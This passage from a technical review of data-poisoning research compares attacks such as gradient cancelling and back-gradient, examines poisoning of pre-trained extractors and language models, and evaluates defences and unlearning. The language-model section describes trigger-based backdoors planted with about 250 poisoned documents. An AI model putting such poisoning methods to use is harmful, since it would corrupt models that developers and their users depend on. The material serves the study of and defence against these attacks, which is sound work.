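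They are weaker evidence about the two methods. The TGDA figures are identical in both papers, although repeated TGDA runs on logistic regression had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. Lu and colleagues probably reused the old figures, in which case the match doesn't confirm that the experimental conditions were the same. The conditions may have differed, because the convolutional network has one fully connected layer in the 2022 paper and in the main text of the 2023 paper, but two in the 2023 paper's appendix.

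TGDA is also a weak baseline. A better approximation of the curvature nearly doubled its effect on logistic regression in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, and a better implementation might strengthen back-gradient too. The choice of target matters at least as much. When Lu and colleagues used the models TGDA had produced as targets for gradient cancelling, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.66 points, almost the same as back-gradient's 2.53. It still did more damage than back-gradient on the two networks.

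### Why the headline results cannot be ranked

How damage is measured can change how the two attacks compare. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues used back-gradient to raise logistic regression's error on three digits from 2% to 4.3%, with 10 poisoned images per 1,000 clean ones. Clipped gradient cancelling raised the error on all ten digits from 7.65% to 18.93%, with 30 per 1,000. In percentage points, gradient cancelling did about five times as much damage. Relative to the original error, the results are close. Back-gradient multiplied it by 2.2 and gradient cancelling by 2.5, and back-gradient did so at a third of the poisoning rate.

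The training sets differ even more. Back-gradient's large effects were on models trained on 100 emails or programs, or on 1,000 digits, while the gradient-cancelling tests used 35,000 to 100,000 clean images. Larger sets seem harder to poison at the same ratio, so the 2017 figures probably make back-gradient look stronger than it is. The main 2023 results also overstate the strength of gradient cancelling, because they use unclipped inputs.

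The papers also measure the amount of poison differently, as a share of the whole training set in the 2017 spam figures and as a ratio to the clean data in the gradient-cancelling figures.

Wrong labels probably do less damage than one might expect, at least to neural networks on MNIST. When Lu and colleagues added one label-flipped image for every clean one, the three-layer network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and the convolutional network 0.07. Wrong labels matter more for detection, because a person checking the data can spot an 8 labelled as a 3.

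Muñoz-González and colleagues averaged their results over several random splits of the data, whereas the 2023 experiments used one random seed for every attack. Using one seed hides how much the results vary, and it may also favour gradient cancelling. The attacker creates the target parameters by altering a model trained on clean data. If the victim starts from the same random parameters as that model, training may end much closer to the target than it otherwise would.

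### Errors in the published figures

Some of the printed numbers are wrong or inconsistent, which matters when the differences are small:

- The 2023 paper gives the targets for the three-layer and convolutional MNIST networks drops of 20.03 and 24.78 points. Their printed accuracies imply 21.53 and 25.89. The discrepancies, 1.50 and 1.11, are exactly the TGDA drops, so Lu and colleagues apparently subtracted from the accuracy after TGDA poisoning instead of the clean accuracy. With the correct figures, gradient cancelling at the threshold τ(2) achieved 88% and 92% of the targets' damage, not 95% and 96%.
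- The same paper describes a 70/30 split of MNIST, which leaves 42,000 training images, but also a training set of 60,000. A ratio of 0.03 could therefore mean 1,260 poisoned images or 1,800.
- In one of its defence results, the drop for clipped poison shrinks from 28.99 to 26.71 points, while the printed improvement is 0.06.
- The 2022 paper lists back-gradient's drop on the convolutional network as 0.09 points, but the accuracies beside it differ by 0.11.
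- The label-flip baseline in the 2022 paper changes each label y to 10 − y. Read literally, this leaves every 5 correctly labelled and gives every 0 the label 10, which does not exist.

None of these mistakes reverses a ranking, but the smallest differences would be doubtful even without them. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 99% has a standard error of about 0.09 points from sampling alone, which is as large as back-gradient's whole effect on the convolutional network. Near 92%, the standard error is about 0.27 points, roughly the gap between back-gradient and TGDA on logistic regression. Scoring both models on the same test images reduces this error somewhat, but the papers don't give enough detail to calculate by how much.

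### What a fair comparison would require

A first test could use logistic regression with 1,000 clean digits and 60 poisoned ones. Moving every poisoned image once by back-gradient would take about 11 million gradients, and 1,000 passes of gradient cancelling would take about 180,000, so an ordinary computer could repeat both attacks many times. Repeating the test with 10,000 and then 42,000 clean images would show how much of the damage in 2017 came from the small training sets.

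The two attackers would need equal conditions:

- Both work from the same clean training and validation images, add the same number of poisoned ones and never see the test set.
- Both clip the pixels after every move and round them at the end to whole values from 0 to 255, so that the poison survives being saved as an ordinary image file.
- Each attack runs once from correct labels and once from wrong ones, starting with the same images.
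- Both get the same computing time for choosing settings, including T for back-gradient and the target for gradient cancelling.
- The back-gradient attacker stores the training history, which avoids the faulty reversal in the 2017 algorithm.

The victim should then train from scratch with at least ten random seeds that neither attacker has used. For each seed, the researchers would also train one model on the clean data alone and another on the clean data plus the same number of randomly mislabelled images, which would let them separate the effect of the optimization from that of bad labels. They could report the accuracy drop for every seed alongside the original error rate.

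Part of the test should use an architecture that neither attacker knew about. In principle, this is harder for gradient cancelling, because its target parameters have no counterpart in a network with different layers. The poison might still do harm there, as TGDA's sometimes did. The comparison should also include at least one defence, run on both clean and poisoned data, because a filter that discards useful examples lowers accuracy even without an attack.

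For deep networks, the comparison should include an exact hypergradient attack like the one Engstrom and colleagues used. Otherwise, a poor result for back-gradient might only reflect problems with the 2017 version. The victim networks should include one with smooth training and a standard one.

One further experiment would separate the effect of the choice of damaged model from the effect of how the poisoned data is constructed. Researchers could train a model on back-gradient's poison and use that model as gradient cancelling's target. Lu and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2023 to test whether an attack wastes poison, and tried it with TGDA. If gradient cancelling could produce the same model with fewer poisoned examples, back-gradient's method of constructing data would be inefficient. If gradient cancelling needed just as many examples but did more damage when aimed at a GradPC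 target, its advantage would lie in the choice of model.

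## Poisoning models built on pre-trained networks

In nearly all the experiments so far, the victim trained a network from random starting parameters. Many developers instead adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset to their own task, because this requires much less labelled data. An attacker may then be able to poison only the smaller dataset used for adaptation, not the original training data.

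An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. A developer can freeze the extractor and train only a new linear layer, or continue training every parameter, which is called full fine-tuning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies frozen extractors. It uses "fine-tuning" to mean training only a linear layer, on the same images that the extractor learned from.

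### A frozen extractor makes the problem linear again

The extractors came from contrastive learning, which needs no labels. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Lu and colleagues used two set-ups, both ending in a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier:

- In the same-dataset test, a ResNet-18 learned from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels. A linear layer trained on its 512 features reached 89.71% accuracy.
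- In the transfer test, a larger ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. A linear layer trained on its 2,048 features reached 93.03%.

The attacker knew the clean data, the extractor's parameters and the training procedure. The attacker added correctly labelled images to the 50,000 clean ones, so a poisoning ratio of 0.03 means 1,500 added images.

Freezing the extractor should help gradient cancelling. The victim is training logistic regression on features, which is a convex problem, so a point with zero gradient has the lowest possible loss. In the same-dataset test, the attacker also has to cancel the gradient for only about 5,000 parameters instead of millions.

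Lu and colleagues checked this by letting the attacker insert harmful features directly, without finding images that produce them. At a ratio of 0.03, accuracy fell by 36.61 points in the same-dataset test, almost exactly the target of 36.71. In the transfer test it fell by 43.02 points, against a target of 43.50. The harmful features were barely larger than normal ones. An attacker usually has to supply images, though, so this is the damage that would be possible if suitable images existed.

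### Adjusting the images directly

The simplest attack adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images using gradients passed back through the frozen extractor. With no limits on the pixels, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points in the same-dataset test and 39.35 in the transfer test, again at a ratio of 0.03. But the images had turned into noise, with values about 100 and 290 times as large as those of clean images.

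Lu and colleagues then clipped the values to the range of the clean data and added a penalty for moving away from the original image. The accuracy drops shrank by about 90%, to 2.50 and 4.40 points. Under the same constraints, TGDA lowered accuracy slightly less, by 2.19 and 3.32 points.

They concluded that constraints weaken the attack much more when the extractor is frozen than when the victim trains the whole network. They compared their results with the 2023 experiments, where clipping reduced the damage by about half. Those experiments had no penalty for changing an image's appearance, so the stricter constraints may explain much of the difference.

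### Finding harmful features first

Since harmful features are easy to calculate, Lu and colleagues split the attack into three stages:

1. Use GradPC to damage the linear layer, which gives the target parameters.
2. Use gradient cancelling to find features that would make training settle on that target.
3. Look for natural-looking images that produce those features.

They tried two methods for the third stage. One trains a decoder, a network that turns features back into images. A plain decoder gave poor reconstructions, so they added connections that also give it details of a clean image. The output then looked natural, but it depended mostly on the clean image, and its features remained far from the harmful ones.

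The other method, feature matching, adjusts each image x to minimize

½γ‖f(x) − z‖² + ½β‖x − x₀‖²

Here f is the extractor, z is the harmful feature vector and x₀ is the clean image where the search begins. The attacker chooses x₀ to be the training image whose features are closest to z. A larger β keeps the result closer to x₀. In the experiments, γ was 1.

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points for the same-dataset test.

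| Attack | Ratio 0.03 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no constraints | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 36.56 |
| Gradient cancelling, constrained | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |
| Decoder | 4.22 | 5.10 | 11.06 | 17.46 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 7.38 | 13.56 | 20.54 |

Feature matching did more damage than constrained gradient cancelling at every poisoning ratio. At a ratio of 0.03, lowering β to 0.05 raised the accuracy drop to 14.37 points, but the pixel values then reached 5.5 times the normal range and a person could easily spot the altered images.

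Even the best natural-looking attack did only about a sixth of the damage that the harmful features it was trying to match would have caused. Lu and colleagues find this surprising, because tiny changes to an image can often alter a network's features dramatically. One possible reason is that an attacker can fool a network by moving the features in any of many harmful directions, while feature matching has to reach one particular point.

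Mismatched labels may also weaken the attack. Each poisoned image takes the label of the clean image it started from, which can differ from the label used to calculate its harmful features. The gradient of a linear layer depends on both the features and the label, so a changed label would spoil the cancellation even if the features matched perfectly.

### Adapting to a different dataset

In the transfer test, feature matching with β = 0.25 seemed far more powerful, lowering accuracy by 21.53 points at a ratio of 0.03, but most of that drop came from 181 invalid images among the 1,500 poisoned ones. These images had unusually large values, and when Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop was only 7.21 points. With β = 0.1, removing 274 such images cut the drop from 33.45 to 6.65 points.

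They repeated the transfer test with other extractors and other adaptation data. All the drops in accuracy below are for a poisoning ratio of 0.03, and the feature-matching figures exclude images with abnormal values.

| Extractor | Adaptation data | Clean accuracy | Constrained gradient cancelling | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 4.40 | 7.21 |
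| Vision transformer, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| ResNet-50, images with captions (CLIP) | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 11.03 | 15.33 |

PatchCamelyon contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some showing cancer, which differ greatly from the photographs in ImageNet. Lu concludes in the 2025 thesis that a drastic change of domain can make models much more vulnerable.

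The experiments don't isolate that effect. The PatchCamelyon test used only 5,000 clean training images, a tenth as many as the CIFAR tests, and small training sets tend to be easier to poison. It also had two classes instead of 10 or 100. The comparison between the same-dataset and transfer tests has a similar problem, because their extractors differ in size, number of features and training method. The transfer test also enlarged each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224, which gave the attacker 49 times as many values to adjust. A better test would keep the extractor, the number of images and the number of classes the same and change only the subject matter.

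### What happens when the whole network keeps training

The only full fine-tuning experiment in the 2024 paper used unlearnable examples, a method that adds slight noise to every training image, so the poisoned share is 100%. The noise makes each image easy to classify during training, so the network learns to rely on the noise and does badly on clean test images.

| What the victim trains | Same dataset: clean and poisoned accuracy | Transfer: clean and poisoned accuracy |
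|---|---|---|
| Whole network, random start | 94.77%, 19.93% | 94.42%, 18.89% |
| Whole network, pre-trained start | 95.22%, 68.79% | 95.09%, 66.05% |
| Linear layer only | 89.71%, 82.16% | 93.03%, 85.15% |

Starting from a pre-trained network considerably reduced the damage from poisoning, and freezing the feature extractor reduced it further. However, full fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on clean data than freezing did. Lu and colleagues took the results for randomly initialized models from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gap between those models and the pre-trained ones, though probably not most of it.

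These results may not hold for gradient cancelling or TGDA, which add a limited number of images to clean data. The paper doesn't test either attack against full fine-tuning. A frozen extractor limits what poison can change, but it also gives the attacker a convex problem, so its overall effect on these attacks is hard to predict.

### Language models and the 250-document study

Developers usually build a chatbot by pre-training a language model on a huge collection of text and then fine-tuning it on examples of questions and answers. An attacker could poison either stage. In most recent experiments, however, researchers plant a behaviour that appears only in certain situations, and use general benchmarks to check that the model otherwise works normally.

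In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 such documents, but not from 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

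Although researchers call this a "denial-of-service" attack, it is a backdoor, so the result is not evidence that 250 documents can make a model worse in general. A trigger is probably much easier to teach than widespread errors, because ordinary text almost never contains it and the clean data therefore do little to counteract the poison. Poison meant to cause errors everywhere is counteracted by all the clean data about the same subjects.

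Souly and colleagues tested how a different backdoor affected a model's general performance. The backdoor made Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, switch from English to German. They gave the model five batches of poisoned text late in pre-training, followed by 995 clean batches. Across eight benchmarks, its accuracy changed by −1.0 to +0.6 points, averaging close to zero.

The changes were also small in *PoisonForge* (2026), which poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for 12 models to alter their behaviour on particular tasks. Scores on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and school science changed by an average of 1.0 point and by at most 3.4. Of the 36 scores, 16 rose slightly. *PoisonForge* fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which may have limited the damage because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only a small number of added ones.

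Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples, either all clean or including 100 poisoned ones. Their test shows how easily one could mistake the effect of fine-tuning for the effect of poison.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
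| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original model, while the model fine-tuned on clean data scored 45 points lower, partly because it no longer answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. Each score comes from 100 questions and one model, so the poisoned model's advantage over the clean one may not be reliable. Even so, a study of general degradation needs a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, because fine-tuning can lower scores without any poisoning.

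### Language models that do get worse in general

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured a general decline from training on naturally occurring posts rather than crafted poison. They continued pre-training four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1.2 million tokens from Twitter. The "junk" posts were short and popular, and the control posts were long and had no likes or replies. They then gave every model the same instruction fine-tuning.

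The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and the model was told to reason step by step when answering them. RULER tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

| Junk in the added training data | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
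| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

A 20% share of junk had almost no effect, while replacing all the control posts with junk lowered the scores by 14.9 and 18.7 points. The control posts also lowered the scores somewhat, from 77.2 and 93.9 without any Twitter data. The junk percentages are shares of the added text only, which is tiny compared with the original pre-training data.

Much of the drop in ARC-Challenge scores came from the model answering without reasoning first. When the test did not ask for reasoning, the drop was only 4.6 points. Later training on clean data recovered only part of the loss, so the damage was more than a temporary change of style. When junk was defined instead as superficial or attention-seeking content, even 80% junk had no clear effect on ARC-Challenge scores.

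These experiments show that bad data can lower a language model's general performance when they dominate a stage of training. They give little information about attempts by an attacker who controls only a small share. In January 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described one such attempt, a campaign asking website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data, but it gave no measurement of the effect on any model.

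No published experiment appears to have used gradient cancelling or back-gradient poisoning to lower a large language model's general performance. The closest work uses hypergradients to improve a model. Engstrom and colleagues computed them for Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it with LoRA. They used the results to choose among 270,679 training examples, which raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 41.2% to 42.5%.

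Computing a hypergradient is therefore possible for at least a small language model. Crafting poisoned text would be a different problem, because both attacks improve an example through many tiny changes, which can be made to pixels but not to words. Gradient cancelling would also have to cancel the gradient for every parameter the victim trains, which could be billions in full fine-tuning.

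## What defences and later removal recover

Most of the accuracy drops so far come from victims who train on whatever data they receive. A developer can filter the data, change how the model trains, or try to repair the model afterwards. All three can lower accuracy even when there is no attack, so the useful comparison is between final accuracy with and without the defence.

### Sever, influence and MaxUp

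Lu and colleagues tested gradient cancelling on MNIST in 2023 against three defences:

- Sever computes every training example's loss gradient and finds the direction along which the gradients vary most. It removes the examples that lie furthest out in that direction.
- The influence defence estimates how much each example affects the model's loss, and removes those with the highest estimates.
- MaxUp removes nothing. It makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

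Sever and the influence defence removed as many examples as the attacker had added, a number that a real developer wouldn't know. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. The poison is unclipped except in the last column.

| MNIST model | Ratio | No defence | Influence | MaxUp | Sever | Sever, clipped poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 22.79 | 21.99 | 22.59 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
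| | 0.1 | 63.83 | 63.51 | 63.65 | 59.79 | 25.53 |
| | 1 | 67.01 | 66.75 | 66.02 | 65.01 | 27.89 |
| Three-layer network | 0.03 | 6.10 | 5.59 | 6.08 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| | 0.1 | 9.77 | 9.32 | 9.76 | 7.66 | 4.46 |
| | 1 | 12.05 | 11.65 | 12.04 | 10.02 | 6.11 |
| Convolutional network | 0.03 | 9.55 | 8.57 | 9.39 | 5.55 | 4.36 |
| | 0.1 | 20.10 | 19.19 | 20.06 | 16.55 | 11.32 |
| | 1 | 23.80 | 23.10 | 23.79 | 21.05 | 12.51 |

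The influence defence never recovered a full percentage point of accuracy, and MaxUp recovered almost nothing. Influence methods usually estimate the effect of removing one example, which may be small when hundreds of others push the model the same way.

Sever recovered 42–47% of the accuracy drop at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, but only 6% for logistic regression at 0.1. Poisoned points are probably harder to detect when there are more of them, because each needs a smaller gradient. At 0.1, the average poisoned gradient has to be only 10 times as long as the clean average, compared with 33 times at 0.03.

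A developer could often do better than Sever by clamping every pixel to the valid range. If the attack's clipped version is the finished poison with its pixels clamped, the developer's clamping would have the same result, and the accuracy drops given earlier for clipped poison would apply. For logistic regression, those drops are smaller than the drops with Sever at every ratio. Adding Sever to clamping recovers only another 0.4 to 1.6 points.

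Lu and colleagues conclude that clipping makes the attack more robust to defences. Each defence does recover less accuracy when the poison is clipped, but the unclipped poison still did more damage after Sever in every test. They also write that clipped gradient cancelling largely outperforms TGDA and gradient matching, even against defences. One exception is the three-layer network at a ratio of 0.03, where clipped gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 2.26 points after Sever, less than the 2.82 points from gradient matching with no defence.

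They don't report what Sever does to a model trained on clean data, so its own cost is unknown.

### Filters that learn from a few known examples

Newer filters have mostly targeted other kinds of poisoning. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has checked a handful of training images. For CIFAR-10 they used 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset turns every image into a list of features. The filter estimates the probability that an image is poisoned by taking a vote among the 22, weighted by their similarity to that image, and removes the image if that probability is at least 0.5.

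In each test of three attacks aimed at a single input, the filter found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It removed 769 to 995 images, so between a third and a half of those were clean. When the verified clean images were picked at random, without balancing the classes, the filter removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200.

Han and colleagues did not test indiscriminate attacks, where a loss of accuracy from filtering would matter more. When the victim trained from scratch, accuracy after filtering was about 5 points lower than without a defence, for example 89.80% instead of 94.87%. Losing under 2% of the images shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so differences in training may be partly responsible. A 5-point loss may be acceptable to someone trying to prevent a dangerous error on a chosen input. But TGDA lowered the accuracy of the same type of network by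 about as much with 3% poison, so against that attack the filter could lose as much accuracy as it recovered.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) limits the damage without identifying the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions on each new input by vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning class leads by 100 votes, an attacker needs about 50 poisoned examples in 50 different parts to overturn the result, because each changed vote can shrink the lead by two.

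The ensemble's certified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs it is guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack of a given size. For the convolutional MNIST network at a poisoning ratio of 0.008, it was 47.22% with 1,200 parts and 50.01% with 3,000.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Splitting 60,000 training images into 1,200 parts leaves 50 images for each model, and splitting them into 3,000 parts leaves 20.

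Lu and colleagues report that DPA is generally effective against gradient cancelling because it makes the accuracy drop smaller. For the three-layer network with 1,200 parts, the drop shrinks from 2.25 points to 1.29. Their table doesn't state which clean accuracy the smaller drop refers to. If it were the undefended model's 98.04%, the poisoned ensemble would score 96.75%, which is higher than the 94.65% it scores without any poison. The drop must therefore almost certainly refer to the ensemble's own clean accuracy. On that reading, the final accuracies are:

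| MNIST model | Parts | Clean, no defence | Clean, DPA | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| | 3,000 | 92.35% | 89.97% | 84.10% | 85.76% |
| Three-layer network | 1,200 | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
| | 3,000 | 98.04% | 92.37% | 95.79% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional network | 1,200 | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |
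| | 3,000 | 99.13% | 93.15% | 96.36% | 91.63% |

Compared with no defence, DPA raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.55 and 1.66 points but lowered that of both neural networks by 2.4 to 4.7 points. Even without poison, the ensembles of networks were less accurate than a single poisoned network.

DPA might still be worth its drawbacks against a stronger attack. Gradient cancelling at a ratio of 0.03 lowers the undefended convolutional network's accuracy to 89.58%, but Lu and colleagues tested DPA only at 0.008. They also appear to have crafted the poison for a single model, so an attacker who designed it with DPA's vote in mind might do more damage than these figures suggest.

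### Limiting each example's gradient

A developer can also limit how far any one example moves the model. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, was designed to protect the privacy of people in the training data. Each time the model updates, it shortens any example's gradient g that is longer than a limit C, and then adds random noise:

g_clipped = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

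DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, which seems well suited to stopping poison. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. They tested DP-SGD, combined with the Adam optimizer, on a logistic regression model that classifies Fashion-MNIST images as dresses or coats. The training set had 10,800 clean images and up to 4,320 poisoned ones, a poisoned-to-clean ratio of at most 0.40. They report drops in accuracy as a percentage of the clean model's accuracy.

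Clipping reduced the largest drop in accuracy from random label flips from 2.8% to 1.1%. It did not help against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which caused a drop of 17.8% without the defence and 21.7% with a clipping limit of 2. Looser limits brought no improvement. Noise gave no further protection against either attack.

The stronger attack's poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 dress images of two kinds. Clipping limits the effect of each copy on the model, but not the combined effect of thousands of copies that shift it in the same direction. The model first learned to separate the poison, then adjusted to the clean images. Hong and colleagues call this poison unrealistic, and deleting duplicates would remove nearly all of it.

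The tests did not include gradient cancelling because it came three years later. At small ratios, it depends on a few examples with very large gradients, so clipping might weaken it considerably. However, an attacker who knew the clipping limit could try to cancel the clipped gradients instead.

### Calculating the worst case for ordinary training

Certification methods leave the training procedure unchanged and calculate how much harm any permitted poison could do. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies one such framework to poisoning, unlearning and privacy. Like *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, it bounds the parameters that training could produce by updating a range for each parameter at every step.

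These ranges are always valid but can be much too wide. In the one-parameter model from the earlier sections, with nine clean points at zero and one poisoned point z between −6 and 6, a training step is

w_new = w − 0.05(10w − z)

A simple interval calculation treats the two appearances of w as if they could take different values at once. Starting from w = 0, it gives:

| Training step | True range of w | Interval bound |
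|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.3 | ±0.3 |
| 2 | ±0.45 | ±0.75 |
| 3 | ±0.525 | ±1.425 |

The true range never exceeds ±0.6, but the interval bound grows without limit. A developer who relied on the bound would conclude that the model might be unsafe, even though the poison can barely change it.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) removed this slack by writing the whole process as one optimization problem. Its variables include whether the attacker alters each training example, the altered values, and the model's parameters after every training step. The objective can be the number of errors on a test set, which covers indiscriminate poisoning. If a solver finds the global optimum, the resulting attack is provably the most damaging one permitted. Unlike Costa and colleagues' exact search for attacks on logistic regression,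 this method doesn't require training to converge.

Exact certification takes a great deal of computation, because problems of this type are NP-hard in general. Sosnin and colleagues achieved it only for small linear models, and their result holds for just one set of starting parameters and one order of the data. Their guarantee covers attackers who alter or replace existing examples, but it does not directly cover the new examples that most indiscriminate attacks add.

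*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test, with a mathematical guarantee, for whether a dataset is poisoned. The test is based on the idea that poison which achieves its purpose must leave a statistical dependence between the clean and poisoned data. Detecting the poison doesn't by itself restore the model's accuracy.

### Removing known poison after training

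If a developer finds the poison only after training, retraining without it removes its influence completely but can take a lot of computation. Approximate unlearning is meant to produce a similar model with much less. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight such methods and gave each the complete list of poisoned examples.

The indiscriminate poisoning experiments used gradient cancelling against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 750, 1,000 or 1,250 poisoned images (1.5%, 2% or 2.5% of the 50,000 training images). Crafting the poison took about a week. The attack put no limit on the pixel values, so a simple range check before training would probably have caught these images. The victim model trained for 100 epochs, and each unlearning method could use at most 10% of that computation, or ten epochs.

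The table gives test accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning, averaged over eight runs. "Kept data" means the training set without the poison.

| Method | What it does | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | continues training on the kept data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | trains a copy to agree with the old model on the kept data and disagree on the poison | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
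| CFk | continues training only the last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk | retrains the last three layers from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Noisy gradient descent | continues training with added noise | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | raises the loss on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | lowers the loss on the kept data and raises it on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
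| Retraining without poison | | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

The eighth method, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the parameters that matter more for the poison than for the other data. The results for indiscriminate poisoning do not include it.

Five of the seven methods made the model worse than before, and three reduced it to random guessing. But training a little longer without the poison, using ordinary gradient descent, recovered 80–87% of the lost accuracy, which is better than the paper's title suggests. SCRUB recovered 50–74%, despite the paper's claim that it "completely fails" against indiscriminate poisoning.

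The comparison with retraining is hard to interpret because it is unclear how long the retrained models were trained. Their reported accuracy rises from 87.04% to 89.24% as the unlearning budget grows from two epochs to ten. If they trained for the same number of epochs as the unlearned models, retraining from scratch beat every unlearning method with the same compute, and unlearning had no benefit here. However, reaching 87% in two epochs from scratch would be surprisingly fast. If the retrained models trained for much longer, gradient descent came within 3 points of their accuracy with a fraction of the compute.

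Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested attacks that barely change overall accuracy, using ResNet-18 and GPT-2, a small language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Some of these attacks caused specific errors. For another, the researchers added harmless random noise to training inputs and checked whether the model still carried a trace of it after unlearning. No unlearning method removed the effects of every attack. Gradient descent, the best at restoring accuracy, typically failed on these tests.

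### Why unlearning falls short

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves the model further than ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. They checked this with logistic regression on features from a clean ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples and retraining changed the parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

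The other explanation is that poison moves the model in directions that clean data barely affect. They tested this with linear regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, each with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 were informative. When they added 1,000 poisoned examples made by gradient cancelling, the gradients of clean data were almost perpendicular to the correction the model needed. When they instead removed 3,200 clean examples, chosen to require an equally large correction, the gradients were more useful for making that correction.

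The synthetic data probably exaggerate this effect, because 950 of the features hardly vary and clean examples therefore barely change the matching parameters. This weak influence may also explain why gradient descent could restore most of ResNet-18's accuracy. Parameters that clean data barely affect also have little effect on predictions for clean data, so a model can become accurate again without reaching the parameters that retraining would have produced. Restoring accuracy would be enough after an indiscriminate attack, but not after one that hides an error in those weakly affected parameters.

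EUk may have done poorly simply because its new layers had not finished training. With 750 poisoned images, its accuracy rose from 29.31% after two epochs to 49.90% after ten.

### Later work on unlearning poison

*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning" for language models, cites the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues as a particularly informative test. A model can stop reproducing a deleted text but keep other effects of training on it, and poison makes some of those effects measurable.

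*MUBox* (2025) concludes that the success of unlearning can differ greatly between attacks and settings. It tested unlearning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 or 5,000 mislabelled images, and separately with backdoors. All but five of the methods it tested removed the backdoors while keeping accuracy high.

These tests also assume that the developer has found all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse quickly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Full retraining is also unreliable then, because the undiscovered poison stays in the training set. If the developer missed a fifth of 1,250 poisoned images, 250 would remain.

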